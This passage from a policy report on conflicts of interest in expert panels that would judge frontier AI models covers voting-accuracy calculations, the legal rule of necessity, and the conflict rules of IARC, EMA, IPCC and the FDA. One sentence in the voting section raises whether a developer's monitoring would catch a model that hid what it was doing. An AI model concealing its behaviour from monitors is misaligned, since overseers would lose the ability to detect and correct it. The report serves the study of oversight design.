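If two specialists who are each right 80% of the time replace two of the generalists, both specialists are right with probability 0.8² = 0.64, exactly one with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and neither with probability 0.2² = 0.04. If both are right, the panel needs only one of the three remaining generalists to be right (probability 0.957). If one is right, it needs two (0.718), and if neither is, it needs all three (0.275). The panel's majority is therefore right with probability 0.64 × 0.957 + 0.32 × 0.718 + 0.04 × 0.275 = 0.853.

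Suppose next that financial ties make the specialists less willing to flag the model. The same steps give the other results in the table.

| Panel | Each specialist's chance of flagging the model | Panel's chance of flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Five generalists | | 76.5% |
| Three generalists, two specialists without bias | 80% | 85.3% |
| Same, specialists biased by ties | 69% | 78.9% |
| Same, more strongly biased | 65% | 76.5% |
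| Same, specialists always vote together | 69% | 74.6% |

Specialists who are right 69% of the time are still worth including. At 65%, bias has cancelled their advantage over the generalists. If two specialists at 69% always vote the same way, perhaps because they worked for the same developer, the five-member panel in effect has four opinions, one of which counts twice. It is then less accurate than a panel of five generalists, even though each specialist is more accurate than any generalist. The pair would have to be right about 72% of the time to match the two generalists they replaced.

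The FDA voting studies give a rough idea of how large the bias might be. Pham-Kanter estimated an odds ratio of 1.49 for advisers tied only to the sponsor. A bias of that size would lower a specialist's chance of flagging the model from 80% to 73%, and the panel would still beat the generalists if the two voted independently. Her estimate for advisers with seats on the sponsor's advisory board, 4.97, is far less certain. It would lower the specialist's chance to 45% and the panel's to 63%.

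This model leaves out discussion, which may matter more than the votes. Suppose the specialists are right 69% of the time and vote independently, but their explanations raise each generalist's accuracy from 65% to 70%. The panel's chance of flagging the dangerous model rises from 78.9% to 83.2%. If their explanations instead lower each generalist's accuracy to 60%, the panel's chance falls to 74.4%. A regulator that removes the vote of a specialist with industry ties but lets her speak therefore keeps much of what she can contribute, along with much of the risk that she will make the generalists less accurate.

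The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. An industry tie that makes specialists less likely to flag a dangerous model may also make them better at recognizing a safe one. Suppose the pair that always votes together is right 69% of the time about dangerous models and 90% of the time about safe ones, while generalists are right 65% of the time about both. The panel with the specialists then misses about two more of every hundred dangerous models than the five generalists do, but wrongly blocks about 12 fewer of every hundred safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, the generalists are the better choice only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 58 times as bad as holding back a safe one. That may well be true of a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, but it probably isn't true of one that sometimes gives bad legal advice.

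The calculation also assumes that the generalists make independent mistakes, although they may all rely on the same test results from the developer. And it assumes that they understand the evidence well enough to be right 65% of the time. On questions where knowledge is scarcest, such as whether a developer's monitoring would catch a model that hid what it was doing, they may be close to guessing. If all five members guess, the majority is right half the time. Replacing two of them with specialists who have industry ties and are right 69% of the time raises that to 64%, even if the specialists always vote together.

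## What does the legal rule of necessity allow when everyone is conflicted?

A judge with a stake in a case steps aside so that another judge can hear it. If every judge who could hear the case has the same stake, recusal would leave nobody to decide it. The rule of necessity lets a disqualified decision-maker act when nobody else has the power to, because a decision by someone with a conflict of interest is considered better than no decision. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007), an article for practising lawyers, quotes a federal appeals court's summary of the rule: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified."

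The rule of necessity depends on who has the legal power to decide, and a shortage of independent experts doesn't trigger it. An AI regulator therefore can't invoke the rule for its advisers just because so many experts on frontier models have industry ties.

### Judges who ruled on their own pay

The leading American case on the rule of necessity is *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges sued over their own salaries. The U.S. Supreme Court traced the rule back to 1430, when an English court let the chancellor of Oxford judge a case to which he was a party because the law provided no way to appoint another judge. A 1668 digest of English law likewise said that if someone sued all the judges of a court, "by necessity they shall be their own Judges".

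The English history of the rule of necessity is not fully settled. *Iudex in Propria Causa* (1974), a study of the maxim that nobody may judge his own cause, argues that by the seventeenth century a man could not try his own case even if he was the only available judge. It cites a mayor of Hereford who was jailed for hearing a land dispute in which he was in effect the claimant, although the town's charter made him sole judge of its court.

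American judges adopted the rule of necessity. In 1822 New York's chancellor, James Kent, kept hearing a case after his brother-in-law became a party to it, because state law provided no substitute. Pennsylvania's highest court wrote in 1870 that a judge with an interest in a case has a duty to decide it if no one can take his place, "however disagreeable it may be".

A dispute over judicial pay is a harder test of the rule than a relative's lawsuit. The US Constitution forbids Congress to reduce a federal judge's pay while the judge is in office, and other federal judges have to rule on any claim that it has done so. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Evans v. Gore* (1920), Walter Evans, a trial judge in Kentucky, argued that taxing his salary was an unconstitutional cut. The justices received federal salaries too, so a ruling for Evans would help all of them. They wrote that they regretted having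 to decide the question, and pointed out that each of them had been paying the tax voluntarily. But Evans had a right to appeal, and no other court could hear his appeal. Congress had also expected the justices to settle the question. During the House debate on the tax, the chairman of the responsible committee told members that only the Supreme Court could say whether it was constitutional.

The justices ruled for Evans, which also benefited them. In 1939 the Court undermined that 1920 ruling by holding that federal judges must pay a general income tax like everyone else, but it did not question the justices' right to hear Evans's case. The rule of necessity determines who may decide a case but does not ensure that they decide it correctly.

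*Will* raised the same problem for every federal judge at once. A federal statute gave judges and other senior officials automatic cost-of-living raises, but for four consecutive years Congress blocked or reduced them, affecting scheduled raises of 4.8%, 7.1%, 5.5% and 12.9%. In 1978 thirteen trial judges sued on behalf of all the judges affected. The trial court gave the case to a new colleague who had joined the bench too late to lose anything in the first two years. That worked for the first lawsuit, but the second covered every judge in office on October 1, 1979, including him.

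The Supreme Court, which had a similar interest in the outcome, explained in stages why it could hear the appeal:

1. The federal recusal statute, section 455 of Title 28, requires a judge to step aside if she has a financial interest in the case or if someone might reasonably question her impartiality. It disqualifies individual judges and does not take away a court's power to hear cases.
2. When one judge steps aside, the court normally assigns another. Here every life-tenured federal judge had an interest, so no substitute existed.
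3. The Supreme Court can act with six of its nine members. If it falls short, the chief justice can send some appeals to a lower appeals court. But even with the power to borrow judges from other courts, nobody could have assembled a panel without the conflict.
4. The rule of necessity was made for this situation. In the words of the English jurist Frederick Pollock, a judge with an interest "not only may but must do so if the case cannot be heard otherwise".
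5. Congress had not abolished the rule when it wrote section 455. The committee reports assumed throughout that another judge would take over from a disqualified one, and the rule had existed alongside an earlier recusal statute since 1911.
6. Section 455 is meant to give people a fair hearing. Using it to disqualify every judge would leave some of them with no hearing.
7. The ban on cutting judges' pay exists to protect the public's interest in independent courts, so the public would also lose if nobody could rule on it.

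The argument rests mainly on the fifth and sixth steps. A law about replacing judges makes little sense where no replacement is possible, and reading it literally would defeat its purpose. The seventh step is less convincing coming from judges, who have an obvious reason to believe that protecting their pay serves the public. The government, which was defending the pay cuts, agreed that the judges could hear the case. The Court said it would examine the question as carefully as if the government had objected, but nobody argued the other side.

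The judges won on two of the four years and lost on the other two. Congress could cancel a raise before it took effect but not afterwards, and in the first year the president signed the law on the day the raise began, hours too late. The justices upheld a distinction that cost them money, though the split result doesn't prove that they were impartial.

Eight justices took part in *Will* (Harry Blackmun did not), although six would have been enough for a quorum. The Court therefore did not limit the rule to the minimum number of conflicted judges it needed. That makes sense when all the judges have much the same stake, because choosing only six would not make the decision any less conflicted, but it makes less sense when some members of a body have far larger stakes than others.

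Courts outside the United States have reasoned the same way. The Supreme Court of the Philippines (1950) heard a dispute over taxing the salary of one of its own members, Justice Perfecto, who had died before the ruling. The justices found the case awkward because its outcome would affect all of them. They decided it anyway, partly because no other tribunal could hear it and partly because American courts had ruled on similar disputes in which their own judges had a stake.

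### Agencies that nobody can replace

The rule also covers government agencies. The Seventh Circuit case *Marquette Cement Mfg. Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1945) arose after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, accused Marquette and 74 other cement producers in 1937 of fixing prices through a shared formula for delivery charges. The FTC took evidence for three years. More than a year later, Marquette objected that the commissioners had already made up their minds, and in 1942 it formally asked all of them to recuse themselves. It submitted 23 exhibits, mostly reports to Congress or the president, in which the FTC had treated this kind of pricing as illegal.

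The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that the FTC had formed an opinion about the cement industry in advance, but still refused to disqualify the commissioners. It thought Marquette had waited too long to object. It also found that Congress had created a procedure for challenging a biased judge but none for challenging an FTC commissioner, and that only Congress could add one. If all the commissioners stepped aside, nobody would ever hear the complaint.

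Marquette replied that the FTC was replaceable because the Justice Department could take antitrust cases to court. The court disagreed. The two bodies might deal with similar conduct, but only the FTC had the job of protecting the public from unfair methods of competition, and nobody could transfer an FTC case to another tribunal. Under this narrow idea of a substitute, an AI regulator with sole authority to approve models could continue to act even if a consumer protection agency could sue the developer over the same model.

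The Seventh Circuit also noted that a company could challenge an FTC order in court before it took effect. Review by judges who don't share the agency's bias makes the rule of necessity easier to accept, but it offers limited protection on technical questions if the judges rely on the agency's view of the facts.

The same appeals court later threw out the FTC's order against the cement producers, with one judge dissenting. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Cement Institute* (1948) and rejected Marquette's claim of bias. The Court reasoned that the commissioners' earlier reports didn't mean evidence could no longer change their minds, and that the cement companies had been free to present their own evidence. It added that disqualifying the whole FTC would have left no agency able to act on the complaint, an outcome Congress had not provided for.

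In both cement cases, the commissioners had formed their opinions while doing their jobs, and none of them stood to profit from the price of cement. The cases would help an AI commissioner who had published reports on dangerous models before judging one, but they would help much less if she owned shares in a rival developer.

### When the whole board has to stand aside

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973) involved a commercial stake. The Alabama Optometric Association filed a complaint with the state licensing board, accusing some Alabama optometrists of unprofessional conduct for taking jobs with a company called Lee Optical. The optometrists did not belong to the association, but every member of the board did.

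All the board members were also in private practice, and the optometrists they were trying to bar made up half of those in the state. If the board had won, its members and the other independent optometrists could have expected to take over many of the barred optometrists' patients. A lower court concluded that this financial interest disqualified the entire board, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the conclusion was justified. But the justices sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider in light of a related ruling by Alabama's highest court.

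| Case | Who had the conflict | What the conflict was | What no decision would have meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evans* (1920) | The Supreme Court | Tax on the justices' own salaries | A judge would have lost his appeal |
| *Marquette* (1945) | The whole FTC | Opinions formed in official investigations | The complaint would have gone unheard |
| *Gibson* (1973) | The whole licensing board | Patients of the competitors on trial | The accused would have kept working |
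| *Will* (1980) | Every life-tenured federal judge | Their own raises | No court could have ruled on the pay cuts |

The difference between money and opinion explains why the FTC could sit and the Alabama board could not. The Seventh Circuit relied on the same distinction in *Marquette*, citing *Tumey v. Ohio*, a 1927 case about village mayors who tried minor offences and received part of the fines they imposed. The Supreme Court had ruled that a judge with a direct, personal and substantial financial interest in convicting someone violates that person's constitutional right to due process. But it left kinship, personal bias and more remote interests generally for legislatures to regulate, so a legislature can leave a biased commissioner in place.

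But money can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in *Evans* and *Will* also had a direct financial interest. Part of the difference is who needed the decision. The plaintiffs in *Will* wanted a ruling, and recusing every judge would have denied them one. The Alabama optometrists wanted to avoid being tried by their competitors, so disqualifying the board protected their right to a fair hearing and took nothing from them.

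Another difference is whether anyone could remove the conflict. Alabama could have put members of the public on its licensing board or let a court hear the charges. Congress had no comparable way to provide federal judges with no stake in judicial pay. The Supreme Court did not make this comparison explicitly, but it fits the results. On this reading, the rule of necessity is weakest where a government created the shortage by choosing who could serve.

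An agency is not disqualified from judging a case just because it also investigated it. In *Withrow v. Larkin*, a 1975 case about a Wisconsin medical board, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the board had not shown prejudice by investigating a doctor and then formally finding probable cause that he had broken the rules. An AI regulator could therefore both test a model and rule on it. But if employees of three developers sat on a board deciding whether a fourth could release its model, they would closely resemble the Alabama optometrists, because each of their employers would gain if the fourth stayed out of the market.

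Even where the rule applies, many lawyers regard it as unfair to the person on trial, yet American state agencies have used it freely. Some states have a central panel of administrative law judges who don't work for the agencies whose cases they hear. A critic of the agencies' practice has proposed that one of these judges decide any case in which an agency might otherwise invoke necessity. The agency could then no longer say that nobody else can decide.

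The drawback is that a panel judge who hears everything from tax disputes to licensing cases may know little about optometry and nothing about frontier models. She could still decide whether a developer had broken a clear rule, with experts from both sides explaining the evidence. She would have more trouble judging whether a developer had tested a model thoroughly enough, because she would depend on those experts for both the facts and the standard.

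### A rule for everyone and a case against one company

The test for bias is looser when an agency writes a general rule than when it judges a particular company. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising aimed at children. Advertising groups asked its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, to recuse himself because he had argued in a speech and in interviews that such advertising exploited children's inexperience. He declined, and the other commissioners, voting without him, agreed that he didn't need to step aside. A trial judge then barred him from the rulemaking.

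The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that order in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979). It held that to disqualify an official, a challenger must clearly and convincingly show that the official has an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the rule. Pertschuk had made broad claims about children and advertising without discussing what any particular company had done. The court reasoned that officials must form tentative views to propose a rule, so barring everyone with a view would make rule-writing impossible. One of the three judges dissented in part.

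Pertschuk's case was also about opinions, so the decision doesn't support letting an official write rules that would raise the value of her own shares. A few months later, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, made that distinction explicit in *Decisional Officials' Participation in Rulemaking Proceedings* (1980). It advised agencies to disqualify officials for prejudging facts only in narrow circumstances. But it recommended that an official abstain if a rule could "distinctively" favour her financial interests or those of her immediate family, with a published exception for very small holdings.

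ACUS also recommended a cooling-off period for new officials if a rule would specifically affect their last employer, if that employer was taking part in the proceeding, or if they had worked on the matter before joining the government. It did not suggest a fixed length. An agency would consider how much time had passed, how general the rule was and how strongly it would affect the employer.

Applied to AI, these standards would let an official who has warned for years about dangerous models help write a testing standard, but would usually keep out someone who had just left a leading developer. The hard part would be deciding when an interest is "distinctively" affected. A standard that costs every developer about the same might not distinctively favour any of them. But if it required tests that only the largest companies could afford, an official with shares in one of those companies would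 have a distinctive interest, even though the standard named no company.

### How many conflicted members may come back?

The court cases offer little guidance on how to limit the damage once necessity applies, but California's rules set limits. State law generally bars public officials from decisions in which they have a financial interest, with an exception for officials whose participation is legally required. Under the regulation on that exception, a body may bring back only as many disqualified members as it needs for a quorum, the minimum number who must be present to act, and may choose them by random draw. A disqualified member can't return just to break a tie, or when the body has enough members without conflicts but some are absent. Returning members must disclose their financial interest.

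Suppose a five-member commission has the sole power to block a frontier model and needs three members for a quorum, but four members have disqualifying interests. Under the approach in *Will*, all five might sit. Under California's rule, the commission would pick two of the four conflicted members at random to reach a quorum, so each would have a 50% chance of taking part.

That keeps two conflicted members off the commission, but the two who return still outvote the one who has no conflict. The draw also ignores the size of each stake, so a member with half her savings in the developer's shares is as likely to return as a member with a small grant from a rival. If only one of the four knows how to interpret the test results, the commission has a 50% chance of losing her. Choosing the members with the smallest conflicts or the most knowledge would avoid this, but whoever ranked them could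 steer the result, which nobody can do with a lottery.

Voting rules can matter as much as the draw. If the law requires three votes to block a model, however many members are present, all three sitting members have to agree, so either returning member could prevent the block by voting no. If the law instead requires three votes to approve a model, either could prevent its approval.

A different written test applies to the National Academies, the private scientific institutions that advise the US government. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires them to make their best efforts to keep people with relevant conflicts off the committees that write their reports. It allows an exception if the Academies promptly disclose the conflict to the public and determine that it is "unavoidable", a word the Act does not define.

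Unlike the California rule, which concerns quorums, this test concerns recruiting. The law rarely requires a National Academies committee to include any particular person. A natural reading is that a conflict is unavoidable if the committee needs expertise it can't find in anyone without the conflict. That situation is closer to the AI regulator's problem than anything in *Will*. The test is also stricter than the FDA's waiver test for committee advisers, under which the agency weighs its need for a person against her conflict and doesn't have to show that it had no alternative.

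The Academies judge their own claims that a conflict is unavoidable, which is a weakness because an institution that has already found a distinguished candidate may not search very hard for another. Disclosure helps only if outsiders can respond to it. The Act requires the Academies to publish the names of proposed members and let the public comment, so a critic could in principle suggest someone equally qualified. A published search would be stronger evidence that a conflict is unavoidable. Without a search like the one Ackerley and colleagues ran for the FDA, the public would have to take an AI body's word for it.

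### Does the rule cover expert panels?

The rule of necessity does not apply to most advisory panels. It is for bodies whose failure to act would leave a legal question undecided, and advisory votes usually don't bind anyone. A regulator can replace an adviser who has a conflict, postpone the meeting while it looks for someone else, or decide without the adviser, and no developer has a legal right to a particular professor's opinion.

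The rule of necessity is poorly suited to the imagined panel from the start of the report. If the regulator claimed that it had to seat the former engineer because nobody else was available, the claim would fail because the statistician without industry ties is eligible, whether or not he can understand the evidence. To seat the engineer for her knowledge, the regulator would have to justify the choice under a waiver test, where the need for expertise counts.

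The rule of necessity applies even less to private evaluators. A developer that hires a research lab to assess its model could choose a different lab. An evaluator may be right that everyone in the field has similar ties, but that doesn't give it legal authority to act as a judge. Courts also don't recognise a developer's need for a favourable report as necessity.

A harder case would be a statute that barred a regulator from approving or blocking a model until a named panel had reported. If every panel member had a conflict and the law provided no way to replace them, their recusal would stop the regulator from acting. A lawyer could argue that necessity should let the panel report. But the cases from *Evans* to *Will* involve courts and agencies with the power to decide, so this argument would extend the rule to advisers. The argument would also be weaker if the regulator could have appointed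 other members before the dispute began.

The rule is more likely to matter for the officials who make the final decision. Suppose a developer tries to stop an AI commission from blocking its model by accusing every commissioner of bias. If its evidence is that the commissioners have publicly warned about the model's dangers, *Marquette* and *Cement Institute* suggest the developer would lose, especially if it waited until after the hearings to object. If several commissioners own shares in the developer's competitors, the developer could cite *Gibson*. The commission would then have to show that nobody else could decide, and even then a court might find that the financial stake made the hearing unfair.

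Virelli's survey of federal agencies, *Recusal in Administrative Adjudication*, found no general standard for when agency officials should recuse themselves from deciding cases. Government ethics rules cover financial and personal ties, but many agencies that decide cases have no recusal rules of their own, or have rules that give little guidance. Whoever drafts the law for an AI commission could therefore decide in advance when its officials must recuse themselves.

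When too few Supreme Court justices can hear an appeal from a trial court, the chief justice may send it to an appeals court. In other cases, the lower court's judgment stands if the Court can't assemble a quorum. An AI law could likewise name substitutes for conflicted commissioners and specify what happens to the AI model under review if none of them can serve. If a model may go on sale unless the commission objects, a commission that recuses itself has in effect approved it, and the developer would benefit from having as many commissioners as possible with ties to the industry. If the model has to wait for approval, the same recusals would help the developer's rivals.

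## What roles can a conflicted expert have short of a full vote?

Most advisory panels can't invoke the rule of necessity, but they can still draw on a conflicted expert's knowledge without giving her a share in the decision. Panel members hear evidence, draft text, discuss it and reach a conclusion, and a regulator can let her do some of these things and not others.

### The cancer agency's invited specialists

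The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, brings scientists together to judge whether chemicals, pesticides and other exposures can cause cancer. Governments use its verdicts to support limits on exposure, so manufacturers, who also pay for many of the studies, have a lot at stake. Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, who worked at IARC, explained in *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (2004) that the agency created the role of invited specialist because it wanted both the best-qualified experts and verdicts whose impartiality nobody could question.

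An invited specialist has knowledge the group needs but a conflict serious enough to keep her out of its conclusions. Under the current rules (IARC, 2019), she may join the discussions and draft only the section on exposure, which covers topics such as how much of a chemical is produced and how people come into contact with it. She can't chair the meeting, write about the cancer evidence or take part in the evaluation. The group tries to reach consensus, and under the 2004 procedure only full members could vote if the group could not agree.

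IARC staff find most experts through literature searches and ask each one to declare any jobs, consulting and research support from the past four years or expected in the future. If an expert has a conflict, they look for a comparable expert without one, and invite her as a specialist only if her knowledge is unique, according to Cogliano's 2022 slide presentation, *Protecting the Scientific Integrity of the IARC Monographs*. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names with a summary of their interests, so that outsiders can report anything missing. The editor of *The Lancet Oncology* reviews a separate set of conflict statements and reports any conflicts alongside the published summary of the meeting.

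Cogliano recommends asking experts for facts rather than opinions. In one of his examples, instead of asking an expert whether government regulation could affect her research funding, the form should ask her to list income and research support from companies whose products expose people to three named chemicals. He had reason to distrust self-assessment, since one expert had explained, "I didn't disclose it because the money doesn't affect my views".

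The role is contradictory. IARC says an invited specialist's conflict warrants keeping her from "developing or influencing" the evaluations, yet lets her join the discussions that produce them. It is hard to see how anyone could contribute usefully to a meeting of about eight days without influencing the result. Outsiders can't measure these specialists' influence, because IARC keeps early drafts private, saying they would give a misleading impression of the final consensus. Unlike with the FDA, researchers also have no published votes to compare.

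Industry groups object to the role for the opposite reason. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that IARC is strict about industry money and lax about ideological and professional conflicts. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, complains that IARC limits experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status. But IARC has also restricted people with ties to campaigners. When it reviewed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, a retired US government scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, attended as an invited specialist. He later became a paid consultant to lawyers suing the manufacturer, and critics objected to that too.

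On the imagined AI panel, the former engineer with shares could serve as an invited specialist. She could describe how the developer trains its models and explain what an entry in a test log means, while others judged whether the model was dangerous. Separating description from judgment would be harder than it is for cancer, where how much of a chemical is used is largely a separate question from whether it causes tumours. How hard the testers pushed a model is part of the evidence about its danger, so the engineer's account of the testing would bear directly on the panel's judgment.

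IARC has a narrower rule that might suit the head of the non-profit that tests the developer's models. A working group member can sit on a panel that considers her own study, but someone unconnected with the study must write or review its summary and lead the panel's discussion of it.

### The European medicines agency's grid

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the European Commission, which decides whether companies may sell them across the EU. It matches each expert's interests to the work she would do, rather than using one special role. Under the policy as Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, described it in 2015, the agency gave every expert an interest level and combined it with her role to decide what she could do. Limits were strictest for chairs and lead assessors, looser for other committee members, and loosest for experts in advisory or temporary groups.

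The European Medicines Agency's current policy (2024) took effect in May 2025 and divides interests into direct and indirect ones. The last column of the table shows my nearest equivalents for AI.

| Interest | Category | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Job at a company, paid or unpaid | Direct | A developer's employee |
| Shares or options in a company | Direct | The former engineer's shares |
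| Advice to a company, paid or unpaid | Direct | A seat on a developer's safety board |
| Running a company's trial at one site | Indirect | Running a test that a developer designed and paid for |
| Company grant to the expert's institution for her work | Indirect | The professor's grant from a rival |
| Direct interest of a spouse, partner, child or parent | Indirect | A husband's shares in a developer |

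Two definitions in the European Medicines Agency's policy would matter for AI. The policy counts contractors that do research or development for drug companies as drug companies. A similar rule might treat the non-profit that tests models under contract as part of the industry, so its head would have a direct interest just by working there. The policy also leaves siblings out of its definition of close family, so the woman whose brother works at the developer would have no family interest under it.

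The grid also includes the expert witness, who gives specialist advice on a particular issue and answers questions but does not join the group in reaching conclusions. This role is narrower than IARC's, because the agency chooses the issue in advance and the witness doesn't sit through the whole debate.

### What impartiality required in two EU cases

Two drug companies challenged refusals that followed the agency's advice, and both cases turned on who had given that advice.

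In 2018 the European Commission refused to let Pharma Mar sell Aplidin for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Pharma Mar objected that experts in the European Medicines Agency's advisory group had ties to a university hospital, one unit of which made cell therapies. In 2020 the EU's General Court ruled for Pharma Mar, treating the hospital as a pharmaceutical company because of that unit. Germany and Estonia appealed. In June 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that such a unit did not make the whole hospital a pharmaceutical company, and sent the case back to the General Court. A broader rule would have disqualified many academic doctors whose own work had nothing to do with the unit.

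D & A Pharma, a French company, wanted to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. After the European Medicines Agency gave a negative opinion, the company asked it to look again, and the agency's committee consulted a temporary group of experts. One of them was a principal investigator for a rival product. The Commission refused authorisation in 2020, and the General Court rejected the company's challenge. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and annulled the refusal. The agency's policy had allowed the expert to take part, but the court held that the procedure left a legitimate doubt about impartiality that the agency could not dispel. The company did not have to prove that he was biased.

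The experts in the Hopveus group advised a committee, the committee advised the Commission, and the Commission made the decision. A conflict of interest in the expert group was still enough to undo that decision. At least under EU law, a regulator therefore can't assume that a role is safe because it is only advisory.

The European Medicines Agency says it reviewed its policy because of both appeals. According to its *Handling competing interests*, temporary experts now face the same rules as committee members, which ends the lighter treatment that had let the Hopveus investigator take part. The agency added the distinction from the Pharma Mar case to its definitions, so a hospital unit that develops or manufactures medicines may count as a company while the rest of the hospital does not. *Revision of Policy 0044* (2025), the agency's presentation about the changes, also describes a single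 three-year cooling-off period wherever one applies and a ban on current jobs, consulting and financial interests in medical device companies.

These changes make the expert witness role more important, since the agency can still use it to hear from someone whom the rules would keep out of a group. The agency may also lose some expertise, because a specialist who would have joined a two-day discussion may now answer only the questions that someone else thought to ask. An AI regulator that could block models would face the same pressure. A developer whose model was blocked would examine every adviser's ties, and an expert who had led work on a rival's model would be the obvious target.

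### The climate panel's exception

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, sometimes lets a conflicted expert keep her full role. Its policy, as amended in IPCC (2024), normally requires an author to resolve a conflict or leave, but it allows an exception when the author makes a "unique contribution" and the IPCC finds that it can manage the conflict without harming the report. A conflict committee, rather than the scientists running that part of the report, makes the decision and must publish the conflict and the reasons for its decision. The panel's elected leaders are not eligible for the exception.

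The IPCC's test for exceptions resembles the National Academies' "unavoidable" test, but it also requires that the conflict be manageable, so an irreplaceable expert with a severe conflict should fail. The IPCC publishes each exception, which lets outsiders challenge it. They can't challenge the more common decision that a tie isn't a conflict, because the IPCC keeps disclosure forms confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

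The policy separates conflict from bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view and handles by putting people with different views on the same team. A conflict exists only where someone could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. *Patent-holders on expert committees* (Thorstensen, 2015) compared several IPCC reports to document how often experts held patents in the areas on which they were advising. A patent on a technology for cutting emissions fits the definition well, since its owner may profit if a report favors the technology. The exception exists for cases like this, where the inventor may understand the technology better than anyone else.

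An AI body that copied the exception would take a larger risk than the IPCC does. IPCC reports have large author teams and outside review, so one author's bias has to get past many people. A five-member panel ruling on one model within weeks has fewer people to catch one member's bias.

### Guest speakers at the FDA

The FDA can invite a guest speaker to present scientific information to a committee without making her a member. Like a committee member, she must disclose her financial interests and relevant relationships, and the agency may withdraw the invitation. But GAO reports that officials can let her speak despite a conflict without a formal waiver or an appearance authorization. She must then acknowledge her interests at the start of the meeting or her talk, and the transcript records them.

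At the 17 opioid meetings that GAO examined, 22 guest speakers gave presentations and 15 of them made statements about their financial interests. Those interests included consulting fees from drug companies and seats on the scientific advisory boards of organisations whose data appeared in studies the FDA had required. The FDA doesn't report how many invited speakers withdrew or declined, and it hasn't published how it decides whether a guest's conflict is acceptable. GAO recommended that it do so.

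The main appeal of inviting a conflicted expert as a guest speaker is speed. A committee member with disqualifying shares needs a published waiver even if she only speaks, but a guest with the same shares can give the same presentation without one. This difference is reasonable if the guest gives a talk, takes questions and leaves, but less so if her talk is the committee's main source of information.

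| Role | Part in discussion | Drafting | Part in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC invited specialist | Throughout | Exposure section only | None |
| EMA expert witness | Answers on a specific issue | None | None |
| IPCC author under the exception | Throughout | Full | Shared with co-authors |
| FDA guest speaker | Presents information | None | None |

### Ending the tie

Divestment, which means selling or giving up the interest, removes a conflict. The IPCC lists it beside recusal as a way to resolve one. University committees that oversee researchers also use milder measures, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Boyd and Bero, 2006), a review for the World Health Organization. They may ask a researcher to keep her consulting separate from her research, or to cut her holding to below 5% of a company. That limit is too high for the largest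 AI companies, because 5% of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion.

Divestment works well for publicly traded shares, because the owner can sell them at the market price. The regulator can ask her not to buy them back for a year or two. US tax law lets regular federal officials postpone capital gains tax when they sell to avoid a conflict, but it excludes special government employees, a category that includes most FDA advisers. An outside expert might face a large tax bill for a few days' work on a panel.

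Shares in a private AI company are harder to sell than publicly traded ones. The owner may need the company's permission to sell, or the company may be the only buyer. If the developer buys back the engineer's shares at a generous price just before the panel meets, the sale ends one conflict but gives the engineer a reason to be grateful to the company. A regulator would need to know who bought the shares and how the parties set the price.

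Many ties can't be sold. The professor could return the rival's grant, but her laboratory might have to lay people off, and she would still need funding next year. An inventor who transfers a patent may still want people to admire the invention. Experts also can't divest family ties, long friendships at a former employer, or habits of thought they learned there. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access to its models can't give up that access without giving up the work that makes her useful.

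Waiting periods address some of the remaining conflicts. In Cogliano's slides, the period for past jobs and consulting is four years. The European policy uses three years where it applies a cooling-off period, while the IPCC considers only current interests. An engineer who left a developer last year and sold her shares yesterday might have no conflict under the IPCC's rules, but IARC would still ask about the job. To limit future ties, IARC expects working group members to avoid paid work related to the substances under review until it publishes the full volume, usually about nine months after the meeting. That would cover a job offer made the week after a favourable vote, but not one made a year later.

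### Does disclosure make advice more honest?

Disclosure is the least disruptive remedy because the expert keeps both her interest and her role. Boyd and Bero say it is also the most common way universities manage conflicts. They point out that studies which disclose industry funding still tend to favour the funder, and conclude that disclosure doesn't eliminate bias. They are right, but this finding doesn't show whether disclosure reduces bias or makes it worse.

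Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 with university students and jars of coins. One student, the estimator, saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money was in it. Another, the adviser, could study the jar closely and suggested a figure to the estimator. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators with these conflicted advisers learned how the adviser was paid, and the rest didn't. The averages below are rounded to the nearest dollar.

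| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, estimator not told | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, estimator told | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, and guessed about $6 below it instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the estimators still guessed higher than they would have without the warning. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may feel a warning gives them moral permission to exaggerate, or may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect.

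In 2011 the same three researchers reported further experiments that supported both explanations. Other results are less negative. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither helped nor hurt. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them refused when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do more good before an expert takes a developer's money than after, which is little help to a panel whose candidates took that money years ago.

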